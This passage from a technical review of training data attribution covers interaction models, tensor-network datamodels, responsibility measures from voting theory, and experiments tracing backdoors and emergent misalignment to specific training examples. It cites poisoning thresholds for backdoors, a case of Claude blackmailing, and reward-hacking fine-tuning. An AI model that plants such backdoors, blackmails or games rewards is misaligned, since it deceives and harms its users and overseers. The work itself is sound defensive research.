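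Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with retraining for six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on MNIST to a small image network on CIFAR-10. For each combination, they retrained without each of 50 groups of examples. Most groups contained 400 examples for which the model gave similar outputs, so redundancy was likely. The interaction-aware estimates had the highest rank correlation with the true effects in all six cases, exceeding that of the ordinary sum by as much as 0.67. The ordinary sum had a correlation near zero in the harder cases, and TRAK and TracIn did about as well as it did. Adding the correction of Basu and colleagues made little difference or made the estimates much worse. The gain would probably be smaller for groups of less similar examples.

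Second-order methods cannot help in the five-example game, because the derivatives at the full training set do not show that removing a third example will end the behaviour.

### Compact models of many-way interactions

Fitting a coefficient for every possible group soon becomes impossible, but some interactions among many groups follow simple rules. Suppose a behaviour appears if the training data includes at least one of six sources. All 63 coefficients for non-empty groups of sources are then non-zero, yet the whole rule is

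v = 1 − (1 − z<sub>1</sub>)(1 − z<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − z<sub>6</sub>).

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* uses this kind of simplicity to fit high-degree interactions from few training runs. The paper distinguishes a function's degree from its rank, which is roughly the number of products needed to write it down. The CP rank is the smallest R for which

v = Σ<sub>r=1…R</sub> Π<sub>j</sub> (α<sub>rj</sub> + β<sub>rj</sub>z<sub>j</sub>).

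The rule for six interchangeable sources has degree six but rank two, because the constant 1 counts as one of the two products. If the behaviour requires all six sources, v is the single product z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub>…z<sub>6</sub>, which has degree six and rank one. For d sources, a sum of R products has only 2dR parameters, however many of the sources interact.

A tensor train, another compact form, arranges the sources in a chain and gives each one two small matrices, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent. Multiplying the matching matrices along the chain gives the prediction. The size of the matrices, called the rank, limits how much information about earlier sources can affect the contribution of later ones. In the five-example game, matrices of size three are enough because they only need to encode the count of flattering replies. A sharp threshold of 250 among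 500 separate documents would require matrices of size 251, so a tensor train is much less compact in that case unless the developer first merges the documents into a few groups.

In the paper's main experiment, small transformers learned to chain additions modulo 31, such as 2 → 6 → 13 → 16. There were 24 groups of training data and ten kinds of question. Each kind depended on two particular steps, and any of three interchangeable groups could teach each step. Groups that taught the same step were redundant, and groups that taught different steps were complementary. The ideal score is a polynomial of degree six, and a polynomial with every term up to that degree would have 190,051 coefficients. A tensor train with matrices of size two can represent the ideal score with fewer than 200 parameters.

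The researchers trained a transformer from scratch on each of 1,024 random combinations of groups, about 0.006% of the 16.8 million possible, and fitted several datamodels to the results. The next table gives each datamodel's error on 256 other random combinations, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average. The last column gives the error, in units of log-probability, when predicting the effect of removing all three groups that teach one step. The kernel datamodel predicts a combination's score mainly from the scores of combinations that differ from it in only a few groups.

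| Datamodel | Error with 512 combinations | Error with 1,024 combinations | Error for joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Quadratic | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Cubic | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Sum of products (CP) | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Doubling the data hardly improved the linear datamodel, because its main problem was its linear form. The cubic datamodel had about half the linear one's error on random combinations but was worse at predicting joint removals. Accuracy on random subsets is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on chosen groups, even when a datamodel includes interactions. The effect of removing a single group was much easier to predict. A baseline that used only the number of groups did about as well as the tensor train (0.556 and 0.559), probably because two other groups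 still taught the same step.

The researchers designed the task to have strong interactions of low rank, which suited the method. A tensor train also works best when interchangeable groups are next to each other in the chain. The researchers included such an ordering among the candidates, but a developer investigating an unexplained behaviour would not usually know which sources are interchangeable. The choice of network also mattered, because a tree-shaped version had an error of 0.766, worse than the linear datamodel.

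In a smaller version with 12 groups, the researchers tried to identify which sets of three groups together taught all the steps a question required. After training on 160 new combinations, the tensor train identified these sets with an average precision of 0.76, compared with 0.32 for the cubic datamodel. With 48 or 64 combinations, the cubic datamodel did better. The cubic datamodel was also at least as good as the tensor train at choosing useful training sets, so finding interactions more accurately did not lead to better choices of data.

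The gains were smaller in more ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on combinations of ten groups of documents, with a sport group and a music group for each of five associations between sport and music. On held-out combinations, the linear datamodel explained 57.9% of the variance in the results (R²), a quadratic one 56.5%, and a sum of products 66.8%. Averaging several such sums raised this to 73.4%. The evidence is limited because it consists of 88 combinations trained with one seed, and the averages come from 15 splits of the same results.

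### When a linear datamodel is good enough

Modelling interactions brought almost no benefit in an experiment on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on all 256 combinations of eight groups of articles. They fitted datamodels to 128 of the results and used these datamodels to estimate each group's Banzhaf and Shapley values. For Banzhaf values, the median error was 17.0% with a linear datamodel and 16.3% with a tensor train. For Shapley values, it was 35.6% and 32.9%. Across all the sample sizes tested, simpler datamodels did better overall than tensor networks.

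These results show that a developer who only wants a value for each group may not need to model interactions. A linear datamodel fitted to random subsets estimates Banzhaf values well even when interactions are strong, so the results do not show that interactions were absent. In fact, without interactions, the Shapley and Banzhaf values would have been identical, and the datamodel would not have had twice the error on one as on the other.

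Another test on AG News used datamodels to predict how naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts, would perform on new combinations of groups. After 128 combinations, the linear datamodel had an error of 0.522 and the tensor train had an error of 0.041. Each group contained articles on a single topic, which probably made groups on the same topic redundant and groups on different topics complementary. The RoBERTa groups instead differed in properties such as article length and the number of wrong labels. The importance of interactions can thus depend on how a developer divides the data, as well as on the model and the score.

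### Searching for the most influential group

Sometimes a developer knows how many examples to remove but not which ones, and must find the group of k examples with the largest group effect. Trying every group is infeasible, because there are more than 10<sup>31</sup> ways to choose ten examples from 6,000. If the effects added up, the best group would be the k highest-scoring examples.

Ranking training examples by their leave-one-out effects can fail when some are redundant. Suppose A and B are near-copies, and either is enough to raise a model's rate of flattery by 60 percentage points. C and D each raise it by 10 points, whatever else is present. A developer who can remove two examples should remove A and B, which would lower the rate by 60 points. But A and B each have a leave-one-out effect of 0, so the ranking selects C and D, and removing them lowers the rate by only 20 points. Recalculating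 the effects after each removal does not help, because once C or D is removed, the other still ranks above A and B.

If the same numbers described how much adding each example improved a model's honesty, A and B would have the largest individual effects, but adding both would gain only 60 points, compared with 70 for A and C. Someone choosing useful training data should therefore avoid redundant examples, whereas someone removing a behaviour should look for groups of them.

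A greedy search that recalculates the effects after each choice often works well for selecting data to add. If extra examples bring diminishing returns and never do harm, the search achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible gain. Complementary examples violate the diminishing-returns condition. If two examples work only as a pair, neither looks useful until the other is present, so a greedy search may choose neither.

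Basu and colleagues used a quadratic score that includes pairwise terms to search for influential groups. On synthetic data, they found groups with higher estimated influence than the top-ranked examples, but they measured that influence with their own second-order formula rather than by retraining.

Heo and colleagues tested a greedy search by using it to select 13,534 of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples for each of seven tasks, then fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on each selection. An example's score in the search rises with its individual influence and falls if it has a positive κ with examples already chosen. The greedy selections averaged 66.9 over the seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for the examples with the highest ordinary influence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the greedy selection scored 52.7, random selection 46.8 and the highest-influence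 examples 19.4. Choosing examples that resembled the task in a language model's internal representations did better on GSM8K, with 58.4, but averaged only 61.1 over all seven tasks. The greedy step took 0.07 GPU-hours per task, after about 31 GPU-hours of preparation that ordinary influence also requires.

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score groups of training examples by their effect on the uncertainty of a model's predictions. They approximate the trained network by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Their "information loss" is the increase in uncertainty about a prediction when a group is missing from the training data. Their "information gain" is the decrease in uncertainty from training on that group alone. Information gain has diminishing returns and information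 loss does not, so the 63% guarantee applies only to information gain.

The two scores suited different tasks, as the example of A and B suggests. A classifier trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images reached 35.3% accuracy when the team selected the images by information gain, compared with 30.8% for random images and 23.2% for those with the highest EK-FAC influence. Information loss did much worse than information gain. Selection by influence did poorly in large part because it chose too many images of some classes. Equal quotas for each class narrowed the gap but did not close it.

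Information loss did best at finding backdoor examples. Tailor and colleagues added a small pattern of pixels to 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 50 from each class, and changed their labels. For a test image with the pattern, they counted how many of the 50 relevant poisoned images were among the 50 that each method selected. Information loss found all of them, and EK-FAC found 5.8%. But simply choosing the images with the most similar internal representations found 98.5%, so the test gives little reason to think that modelling interactions mattered. The scores also have no sign, so they don't show whether an example promotes or suppresses a behaviour.

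### The cost of estimating interactions

Measuring the interaction between two examples by retraining takes four training sets, compared with two for a leave-one-out effect. Distinguishing an interaction from the noise between runs also takes about twice as many runs on each set as it does for a leave-one-out effect of the same size, so the total is about four times as many runs. A fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples has almost 18 million pairs to test.

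Researchers who retrain therefore work with a few coarse groups. Even so, the sport and music experiment took 96 fine-tuning runs for ten groups, and the RoBERTa experiment took 4,608 runs for eight, because it tested every combination of groups in 18 set-ups. Coarse groups also hide any interactions between examples in the same group.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, do most of the computation in advance. To build AirRep, the method that Dagli and colleagues compared with STRIDE, they fine-tuned a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on 10,000 different subsets of 1,000 examples each. They used the results to train a text encoder that predicts which of two subsets will help more with a given prompt. AirRep scores a group by a weighted average in which the examples most relevant to the prompt count most, so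 an example's weight depends on the rest of the group. On four fine-tuning datasets, its average LDS was 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient method. However, the weights don't account for how similar the examples are to each other, so two copies of a relevant example both receive a high weight.

None of these papers tests its method on sycophancy or deception, and the only backdoor test used an image classifier. The closest language-model test is Sun and colleagues' on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, where AirRep's LDS was 0.46 and the best gradient method's was 0.27. That test measured how well the model predicted the responses, not whether it behaved unsafely.

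A developer who suspects only a few sources could measure their interactions directly by fine-tuning on every combination of them. Four sources have 16 combinations, so using five seeds for each would take 80 fine-tuning runs and give an estimate of every interaction.

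## Responsibility when more examples were present than needed

A developer might want to know how much influence flattering reply A could have across all the training sets that might include it, or how much A contributed to the sycophancy of one particular model trained on all five replies. Banzhaf and Shapley values measure influence across possible training sets, so they do not depend on which set the developer used. If the developer had trained a model on A, B and C alone, D would have contributed nothing to its sycophancy, but D's Banzhaf value would still be 0.375.

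The leave-one-out effect does depend on the training set, but it is 0 for each of the five replies when all of them are present. If it measured contribution, the five replies together would have made the model sycophantic even though none of them contributed. The sycophancy is overdetermined, meaning that the training set contained more examples than were needed to produce it.

Legal theorists and philosophers have long argued about responsibility for overdetermined outcomes, and voting theorists have turned some of their answers into numerical measures. This work was about voters, poisoners and polluting firms, so applying the measures to training examples extends it.

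### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, describe three walkers who find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree trunk. Two people are enough to lift the trunk, but all three lift it together. The jogger would still have been freed if any one of them had not helped, so none of them caused the rescue if a cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened.

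Many legal theorists handle such cases with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An action contributed to an outcome if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been without that action. Any two of the walkers form such a set, so all three contributed to the rescue.

*A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2008) gives two versions of the test for votes. Suppose a motion passed, and let S be the set of people who voted yes. A member of S passes the NESS test if they are critical in some winning coalition. They pass the stricter version, NESS*, if they are critical in a winning coalition that contains only members of S.

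A poisoning case illustrates the difference. Ms Borgia serves Giovanni poisoned mushrooms and poisoned wine, either of which would kill him. He consumes both and dies. Drinking the wine contributed to his death, because poisoning the wine and drinking it were together enough to kill him. But if Ms Borgia had not poisoned the wine, drinking it would have contributed nothing, even though it could have been part of a lethal combination.

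Felsenthal and Machover also give an example with six voters. A motion passes if a, b and c all vote yes, if a, b and d do, or if a, e and f do. Everyone except f votes yes. Voters a, b, c and d pass both versions of the test, although c and d could each have replaced the other. Voter e is critical only in coalitions that include f, who voted no, so e passes NESS but not NESS*.

Felsenthal and Machover suggest that whether NESS or NESS* is right depends on whether voting no is an act. If it is an act just like voting yes, imagining that f had voted yes is as reasonable as imagining that d had voted no, which favours NESS. If it is merely the absence of an action, e is like Giovanni drinking harmless wine, which favours NESS*.

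NESS* suits training data better, because a document left out of the training set does not count as a vote against sycophancy. If document e makes models flatter people only in combination with document f, and f was not in the training set, then e did nothing to make this model flatter people. Training data also has no fixed membership, unlike a committee, so nobody can list all the documents a developer might have used, and almost any document could be critical when combined with the right hypothetical documents.

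Both versions apply only to examples in the training set, so they cannot identify a harmful omission, such as the gap in safety training that Kutasov and colleagues blamed for Claude's blackmail. They also assume monotonicity, meaning that adding examples never removes the behaviour. If some examples suppress the behaviour, a model trained on a subset may show it only because the subset lacks those examples, which makes it less clear what passing the test means.

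### Counting the sets that needed an example

Felsenthal and Machover turn the test into a measure by counting coalitions:

responsibility of v = (winning subsets of S in which v is critical) / (all winning subsets of S).

This is the probability that v could have stopped the motion, given that it passed and that every coalition within S was equally likely. James Coleman had proposed the same ratio in 1971 as a measure of a voter's power to prevent action. If three voters all vote yes, each has a responsibility of 1/2 under majority rule and 1 if the motion needed all three votes.

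For the six voters, Felsenthal and Machover calculate the ratio both ways:

| Voter | Vote | Counting all winning coalitions (NESS) | Counting only those within S (NESS*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | 1 | 1 |
| b | yes | 9/17 | 1 |
| c | yes | 3/17 | 1/3 |
| d | yes | 3/17 | 1/3 |
| e | yes | 5/17 | 0 |
| f | no | 0 | 0 |

The NESS column assigns e more responsibility than c or d, which is odd because e's vote could not have helped without f's. Felsenthal and Machover find a similar problem when a, b, e and f vote yes instead. Voters a, e and f are then critical and b is not, but counting all winning coalitions still gives b 9/17 and e and f only 5/17 each. They think a voter who was critical should never bear less responsibility than one who was not. They prefer the NESS* count because it always meets this condition.

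In the five-example game, 16 of the 32 possible training sets make the model sycophantic, and A is critical in six of them. With all five replies present, A's responsibility is therefore 6/16, or 0.375. This equals its Banzhaf value only because exactly half of the training sets produce the behaviour. If two replies were enough, 26 training sets would produce it and A would be critical in four of them. Its responsibility would then be 4/26, about 0.15, but its Banzhaf value would be 4/16, or 0.25, because the Banzhaf value averages over all 16 coalitions of the other replies, whether or not the behaviour occurs.

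This measure still describes one training run by averaging over others that never happened. Felsenthal and Machover treat all coalitions as equally likely because they assume they know nothing about the voters except how they voted, and they call the result a benchmark. Developers usually know more. They might know, for example, that all five replies came from one contractor, so the training data would have included either all of them or none.

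Braham and van Hees count the same coalitions but divide each voter's count by the total for all voters, so the shares add up to 1. In the five-example game, each reply's share is 1/5 whatever the threshold. Felsenthal and Machover object that neither these shares nor Shapley and Shubik's index distinguishes majority rule from unanimity. A voter's share can also fall when the voter gains weight, but Braham and van Hees answer that moving weight between voters changes the causal relations.

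In one of Braham and van Hees' cases, one firm dumps two litres of a toxin into a river and another dumps half a litre. One litre is enough to kill all the fish. Braham and van Hees treat each half-litre as a separate action, which makes five actions, any two of which are enough to kill all the fish. The firms' shares are then 4/5 and 1/5.

The arithmetic is the same if one contractor supplied four flattering replies, another supplied one, and two were enough to make the model sycophantic. The smaller contractor bears a fifth of the responsibility, even though its reply could not have caused the sycophancy alone and withholding it would not have prevented it. If each contractor's replies were counted as a single unit, the smaller contractor's share would be zero, because the other's replies were enough on their own.

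Braham and van Hees distinguish causal contribution from moral responsibility, which also depends on factors such as a person's authority and how voluntarily they acted. Felsenthal and Machover define responsibility as causal contribution. Only this second definition makes sense for a training example, which has no authority and makes no choices, but it is not enough for judging the contractor who wrote the example.

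### How close an example was to being pivotal

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid averaging. They define a voter's degree of responsibility as

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change, without changing the outcome, for the voter to become critical. The degree is 0 if no such changes exist. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is critical, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six has a degree of 1. In the five-example game, A becomes pivotal once two other replies are gone, so its degree is 1/3.

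Their definition also allows changes from no to yes. In the six-voter example, e becomes critical if b switches to no and f to yes, which gives e a degree of 1/3. Counting only removals makes more sense for training data, for the same reason that NESS* is the better test.

Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their measure gives a degree of 1 to both the only voter in a 1–0 election and each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although someone who voted with 99 others may feel less responsible. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The formula is also somewhat arbitrary. Harder, Jantsch and colleagues (2023), in *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions*, allow other decreasing functions of k, such as 1/2<sup>k</sup>, which would lower A's degree from 1/3 to 1/4.

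Counting how many examples must change ignores differences in their strength. Suppose reply A counts double, B, C and D count once each, and the model becomes sycophantic when the total reaches three. With all four present, removing B makes A pivotal, and removing A makes B pivotal, so both have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest using weights instead. An example's degree is then its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight that must change to make it pivotal. This gives A a degree of 2/3 and B a degree of 1/3.

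Their approach can also represent how an outcome came about, which a list of winning coalitions does not. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Either throw would have broken the bottle, but in a causal model that includes which rock hit it, Billy's throw is not a cause. A reply that the model is trained on after it has already become sycophantic may be like Billy's rock. But the comparison fails if the later reply strengthens the behaviour or keeps it from fading, so the model's final behaviour alone doesn't show whether that reply was a cause.

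### Blame before and after training

People may deserve less blame if they could not have known what their actions would do. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the expected value of their degree of responsibility, given what they know. In a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

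Suppose a contractor supplies reply A and thinks each of the other four replies is equally likely to be in the training set or not. There are 16 possibilities. In six of them, exactly two of the others are present and A's degree of responsibility is 1. In four, three are present and it is 1/2. In one, all four are present and it is 1/3. In the remaining five the model does not become sycophantic. The contractor's degree of blame is

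(6/16 × 1) + (4/16 × 1/2) + (1/16 × 1/3) = 25/48,

or about 0.52. If the contractor learns that the model became sycophantic, the expected degree of responsibility rises to about 0.76. If the contractor then learns that all five replies were in the training set, it falls to 1/3. The 0.52 is a measure of A's influence before training, and the 1/3 is a measure of its contribution to the run that happened. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ over whether to consider what a person knew beforehand, what they should have known, or what they know afterwards.

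### The smallest group that could have changed the outcome

Beisbart measures what voters can do together. For a given coalition S, a voter's rank is the size of the smallest group that includes the voter and could have changed the outcome by voting differently. A critical voter has rank 1. Beisbart then calculates the probability of each rank. In Wilmers' committee, where no voter is ever critical, each voter has rank 2 with probability 2/3 and rank 3 with probability 1/3.

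In the five-example game, if all 32 training sets are equally likely, A has rank 1 with probability 0.375, rank 2 with probability 0.5 and rank 3 with probability 0.125. These probabilities describe influence. In the actual run, A's rank is 3, because removing A and any two other replies would have ended the behaviour.

The full set of rank probabilities can reveal differences that Banzhaf values miss. Suppose one behaviour requires any three of four examples, and another requires either of two complementary pairs. Each example has a Banzhaf value of 3/8 for both behaviours, but it has rank 3 with probability 1/8 for the first and never for the second. However, in the five-example game, thresholds of one and five give identical probabilities when all training sets are equally likely, even though the actual ranks with all five examples present are 5 and 1 respectively.

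Beisbart considers the objection that some groups of voters would find it hard to act together, and replies that his measure concerns only whether the voting rule gives them the opportunity. This objection matters less for training data, because examples do not have to agree on anything. A developer can remove any group of examples it can identify.

A more serious problem for attribution is that even an irrelevant example has a rank. If the training set also contains a recipe, the group made up of the recipe, A, B and C can end the sycophancy, so the recipe has rank 4. Beisbart discusses a stricter definition that excludes such cases by requiring each voter to be essential to their group. He rejects it because a voter's rank would then depend on their own vote, and a measure of power should depend only on the opportunities that other people's votes create. This dependence is not a drawback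 when measuring an example's contribution to a past training run, because the example's presence in the training set is part of what happened.

### Partial efficacy

In JOP Blog's *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, Arash Abizadeh argues that people can exercise power even when they could not have changed the outcome. He gives the example of two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Each helped cause the death, though neither shot was necessary.

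Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, therefore give partial credit. In terms of training data, the efficacy of example i in a training set S that shows the behaviour is:

- 1 if i is in S and removing it would end the behaviour;
- 0 if i is not in S;
- otherwise, the average of i's efficacy over all the training sets that still show the behaviour after the removal of one example from S.

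The last rule applies repeatedly until the outcome is no longer overdetermined. Abizadeh and Vetta also describe the calculation as a random walk that removes examples one at a time, choosing at random among those whose removal leaves the behaviour in place. An example's efficacy is the probability that it becomes pivotal at some point. In the five-example game, A becomes pivotal if it survives two removals, so its efficacy is 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5. When three people all vote yes under majority rule, each has an efficacy of 2/3.

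Abizadeh and Vetta measure voting power by averaging efficacy over all possible votes, including votes against motions that fail. Only the efficacy score for the training set the developer used is relevant to contribution.

One objection is that the group caused the outcome but no individual member did. Abizadeh and Vetta find it implausible that a group could cause something when none of its members plays a causal role. Efficacy scores do have a practical drawback for developers, though. If a backdoor requires 250 planted documents and 500 are present, each document has an efficacy of 0.5, but the backdoor would still work if any 250 were removed.

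### How much the measures disagree

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) report that some philosophers think causation comes in degrees, and that some of them also think the degrees can be measured. The disagreement matters here because the values vary a good deal. The next table gives the values for each reply in the five-example game, with all five examples present, at every possible threshold.

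| Replies needed | Leave-one-out effect | Banzhaf value | Felsenthal and Machover | Chockler and Halpern | Abizadeh and Vetta | Smallest critical group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unlike the Banzhaf value, all three measures of contribution rise with the threshold and reach 1 when every reply was necessary.

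The disagreements are larger when examples differ in strength. Braham and van Hees describe a committee of five that adopts a proposal if member 1 supports it or if at least three of the other four do. The equivalent in training data would be one blatantly flattering reply that is enough by itself, and four mild ones of which any three are enough. With all five present, the measures give:

| Measure | Blatant reply | Each mild reply |
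|---|---|---|
| Braham and van Hees, counting only sets with no unnecessary members | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Braham and van Hees, counting all sets that needed the reply | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Felsenthal and Machover | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Chockler and Halpern, without weights | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Abizadeh and Vetta | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Braham and van Hees reject the count in the top row because member 1 can do alone what the others can do only together. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives every reply the same value because each becomes pivotal after two removals.

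The measures agree more on which examples contributed than on how much each contributed. If only removals count, the measures of Felsenthal and Machover, Chockler and Halpern, and Abizadeh and Vetta are all above zero for exactly the examples that pass NESS*. Reporting that an example contributed is therefore safer than reporting how much.

### Estimating contribution in a real training run

Estimates of an example's responsibility can vary widely in practice. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B using 500 poisoned examples, and their results suggested that the attack needed somewhere between 80 and 380 of them. If the examples are interchangeable and the threshold is sharp, the smallest group whose removal would end the attack has between 121 and 420 members. Each poisoned example then has a degree of responsibility between 1/420 and 1/121 by Chockler and Halpern's measure, and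 an efficacy between 0.16 and 0.76 by Abizadeh and Vetta's. By Felsenthal and Machover's measure, its responsibility could be between practically zero and 0.52.

Real behaviours also come in degrees, so these measures require a cut-off. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the success rate of their Llama backdoor. With 10,000 training examples in total, the fitted rate passes 50% at 19 poisoned examples and 80% at 33. If the training set contained 50 poisoned examples, ending the behaviour would require removing at least 32 of them with a cut-off of 50%, or at least 18 with a cut-off of 80%. Each poisoned example's degree of responsibility in the same model would therefore be 1/32 or 1/18, depending on the cut-off.

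A developer who wants to remove a behaviour mainly needs the size of the smallest critical group. If the examples are interchangeable, the developer can find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds. For 500 examples this takes about nine rounds of retraining, with several seeds in each round. The developer can then work out the other measures by arithmetic.

When examples differ, the search is much harder. Chockler and Halpern show that the degree of responsibility is generally hard to compute, even for someone who knows how the outcome depends on each vote. A developer has to retrain a model to learn the outcome for even one training set. The developer can show that an example passes NESS* by finding one subset of the training set that produces the behaviour with the example but not without it, whereas showing that the example fails would require showing that no such subset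 exists.

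## Which examples cause emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is hard to attribute to individual examples because thousands of fine-tuning examples teach much the same lesson. Paulo and colleagues tested whether some of these examples matter more than others. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, using datasets from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained on 5,900 of the 6,000 examples in each dataset and kept the other 100 to check how often the model gave bad advice on the same subject.

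To get a gradient for misalignment in general, Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of their 44 questions from the misaligned model. They weighted each answer's gradient by how far its grade was above or below the average for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore count with opposite signs, and whatever they have in common, such as being in English, largely cancels out. They then compared the result with each training example's gradient, using either EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature of the loss, or cosine similarity, which uses only the directions of the gradients. EK-FAC ranked the examples slightly better, but cosine similarity was much faster and its rankings were mostly similar.

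They also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and responses. WildGuard labelled every example unsafe, so they ranked them by its confidence.

### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

Paulo and colleagues tried different methods of choosing 1,180 of the 5,900 career-advice examples to remove, and trained twelve new models for each method. The rates are approximate.

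| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | 45% |
| Most influential 20% (EK-FAC) | 40% |
| Least influential 20% (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% (WildGuard) | little change |
| Least harmful 20% (WildGuard) | 47% |

The gap of almost 15 points between removing the most and the least influential examples shows that the ranking is informative. The gap was in the same direction for the other two datasets and for ten Qwen and Llama models, though it was sometimes smaller. Repeating some of the remaining examples to give every model the same number of updates made almost no difference. But a model trained without the 1,180 most influential examples would still be badly misaligned.

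WildGuard was at a disadvantage here because all the examples were harmful. In a mixture of half good and half bad advice, it ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. But removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top 20%. A classifier that recognises bad advice therefore doesn't necessarily identify which bad advice changes the model most.

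### Why most of the examples are replaceable

Training on a random 5% of the data, 295 of the 5,900 examples, gave a slightly higher misalignment rate than training on all of it. The full set contains twenty separate groups of that size, and almost any one of them would be enough to cause the misalignment. The leave-one-out effect of a typical example must therefore be close to zero.

The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% of the examples the team selected. Training on 1% of the examples caused little misalignment, possibly because the training was so short. With 16 examples per update, those 59 examples provide only four updates, and the learning rate took ten updates to reach its maximum. When the team repeated the examples to match the usual number of updates, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced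 almost none.

These tests used only the top and bottom of the ranking, so they couldn't show whether influence also varied among the examples in between. Paulo and colleagues therefore divided the ranked examples into ten equal groups and trained on each group separately. Misalignment mostly rose with predicted influence, though not at every step. Training on the tenth ranked most influential gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and the tenth ranked least influential gave a rate about 20 points lower. Ranking by WildGuard gave a similar but mostly weaker trend.

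The extremes were thus 40 points apart when the team trained on a tenth of the data, but only 15 points apart when they removed a fifth of it. A voting game with unequal weights is similar. Suppose 50 committee members have three votes each, another 50 have one vote each, and a motion needs ten votes. If everyone votes yes, removing any 20 members doesn't change the result. But if only four members vote yes, the motion passes if they have three votes each and fails if they have one each. The weights therefore affect the result only when few members vote yes.

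The least influential examples do not fit a game like this, because they can raise or lower the misalignment rate depending on which other examples are present. Training on them alone still misaligns the model, but removing them from the full set raises the misalignment rate. Monotonicity therefore fails, even though every example in the set is harmful. These examples may dilute the others' effect by taking up updates that would otherwise go to more potent examples.

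This change of direction is an interaction between examples, and only retraining revealed it. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores, which give each example a single number, cannot show how different types of example interact.

### Broad misalignment or a well-learned narrow task?

The scores may measure how well each example teaches a model to give bad advice, with broad misalignment following from learning this narrow task. There is some evidence for this: training on the least influential 20% of the examples lowered the rate of bad advice on the original subject from about 95% to just under 80%. Some of those examples are barely wrong, such as one that recommends a beginners' course in project management to a software engineer with 14 years' experience. By contrast, one of the most influential examples tells a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to become a lead scientist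 at NASA.

The measure of broad misalignment also overlaps with the narrow task. Many of the 44 questions ask for practical advice, such as how to put out a pan of burning oil, and safety questions generally drew the most misaligned answers. A model that had learned only to give bad advice on every subject would do badly on these questions.

The narrow task probably does not explain the whole ranking, though. The fall from 95% to just under 80% is a relative drop of about a sixth, while the least influential tenth of the examples lowered broad misalignment by about two-fifths (20 points, from a rate that was probably close to 50%). This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different subsets. Paulo and colleagues also had a language model grade the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, subtlety and other properties. Wrongness and overconfidence were only moderately correlated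 with influence, and choosing examples by these grades changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence.

A model can also learn a narrow form of bad behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The model's hacking score on new tasks rose from 21 to 64 out of 100, but it gave misaligned answers to general questions at most 1.4% of the time.

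For now, it is safest to assume that Paulo and colleagues' influence scores measure both how strongly an example teaches bad advice and how far the model generalises from it, in unknown proportions. To separate the two, someone would have to train one model on high-influence examples and another on low-influence examples until both gave bad advice on the original subject equally often, then compare their answers to unrelated questions. Paulo and colleagues did not run this test.

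### Models disagree about which examples matter

The ranking also depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues calculated scores for the same examples with several models and compared the rankings. For the advice about cars, most correlations between models ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. For careers and education, some were negative. Rankings from two runs of the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so noise accounts for only part of the disagreement.

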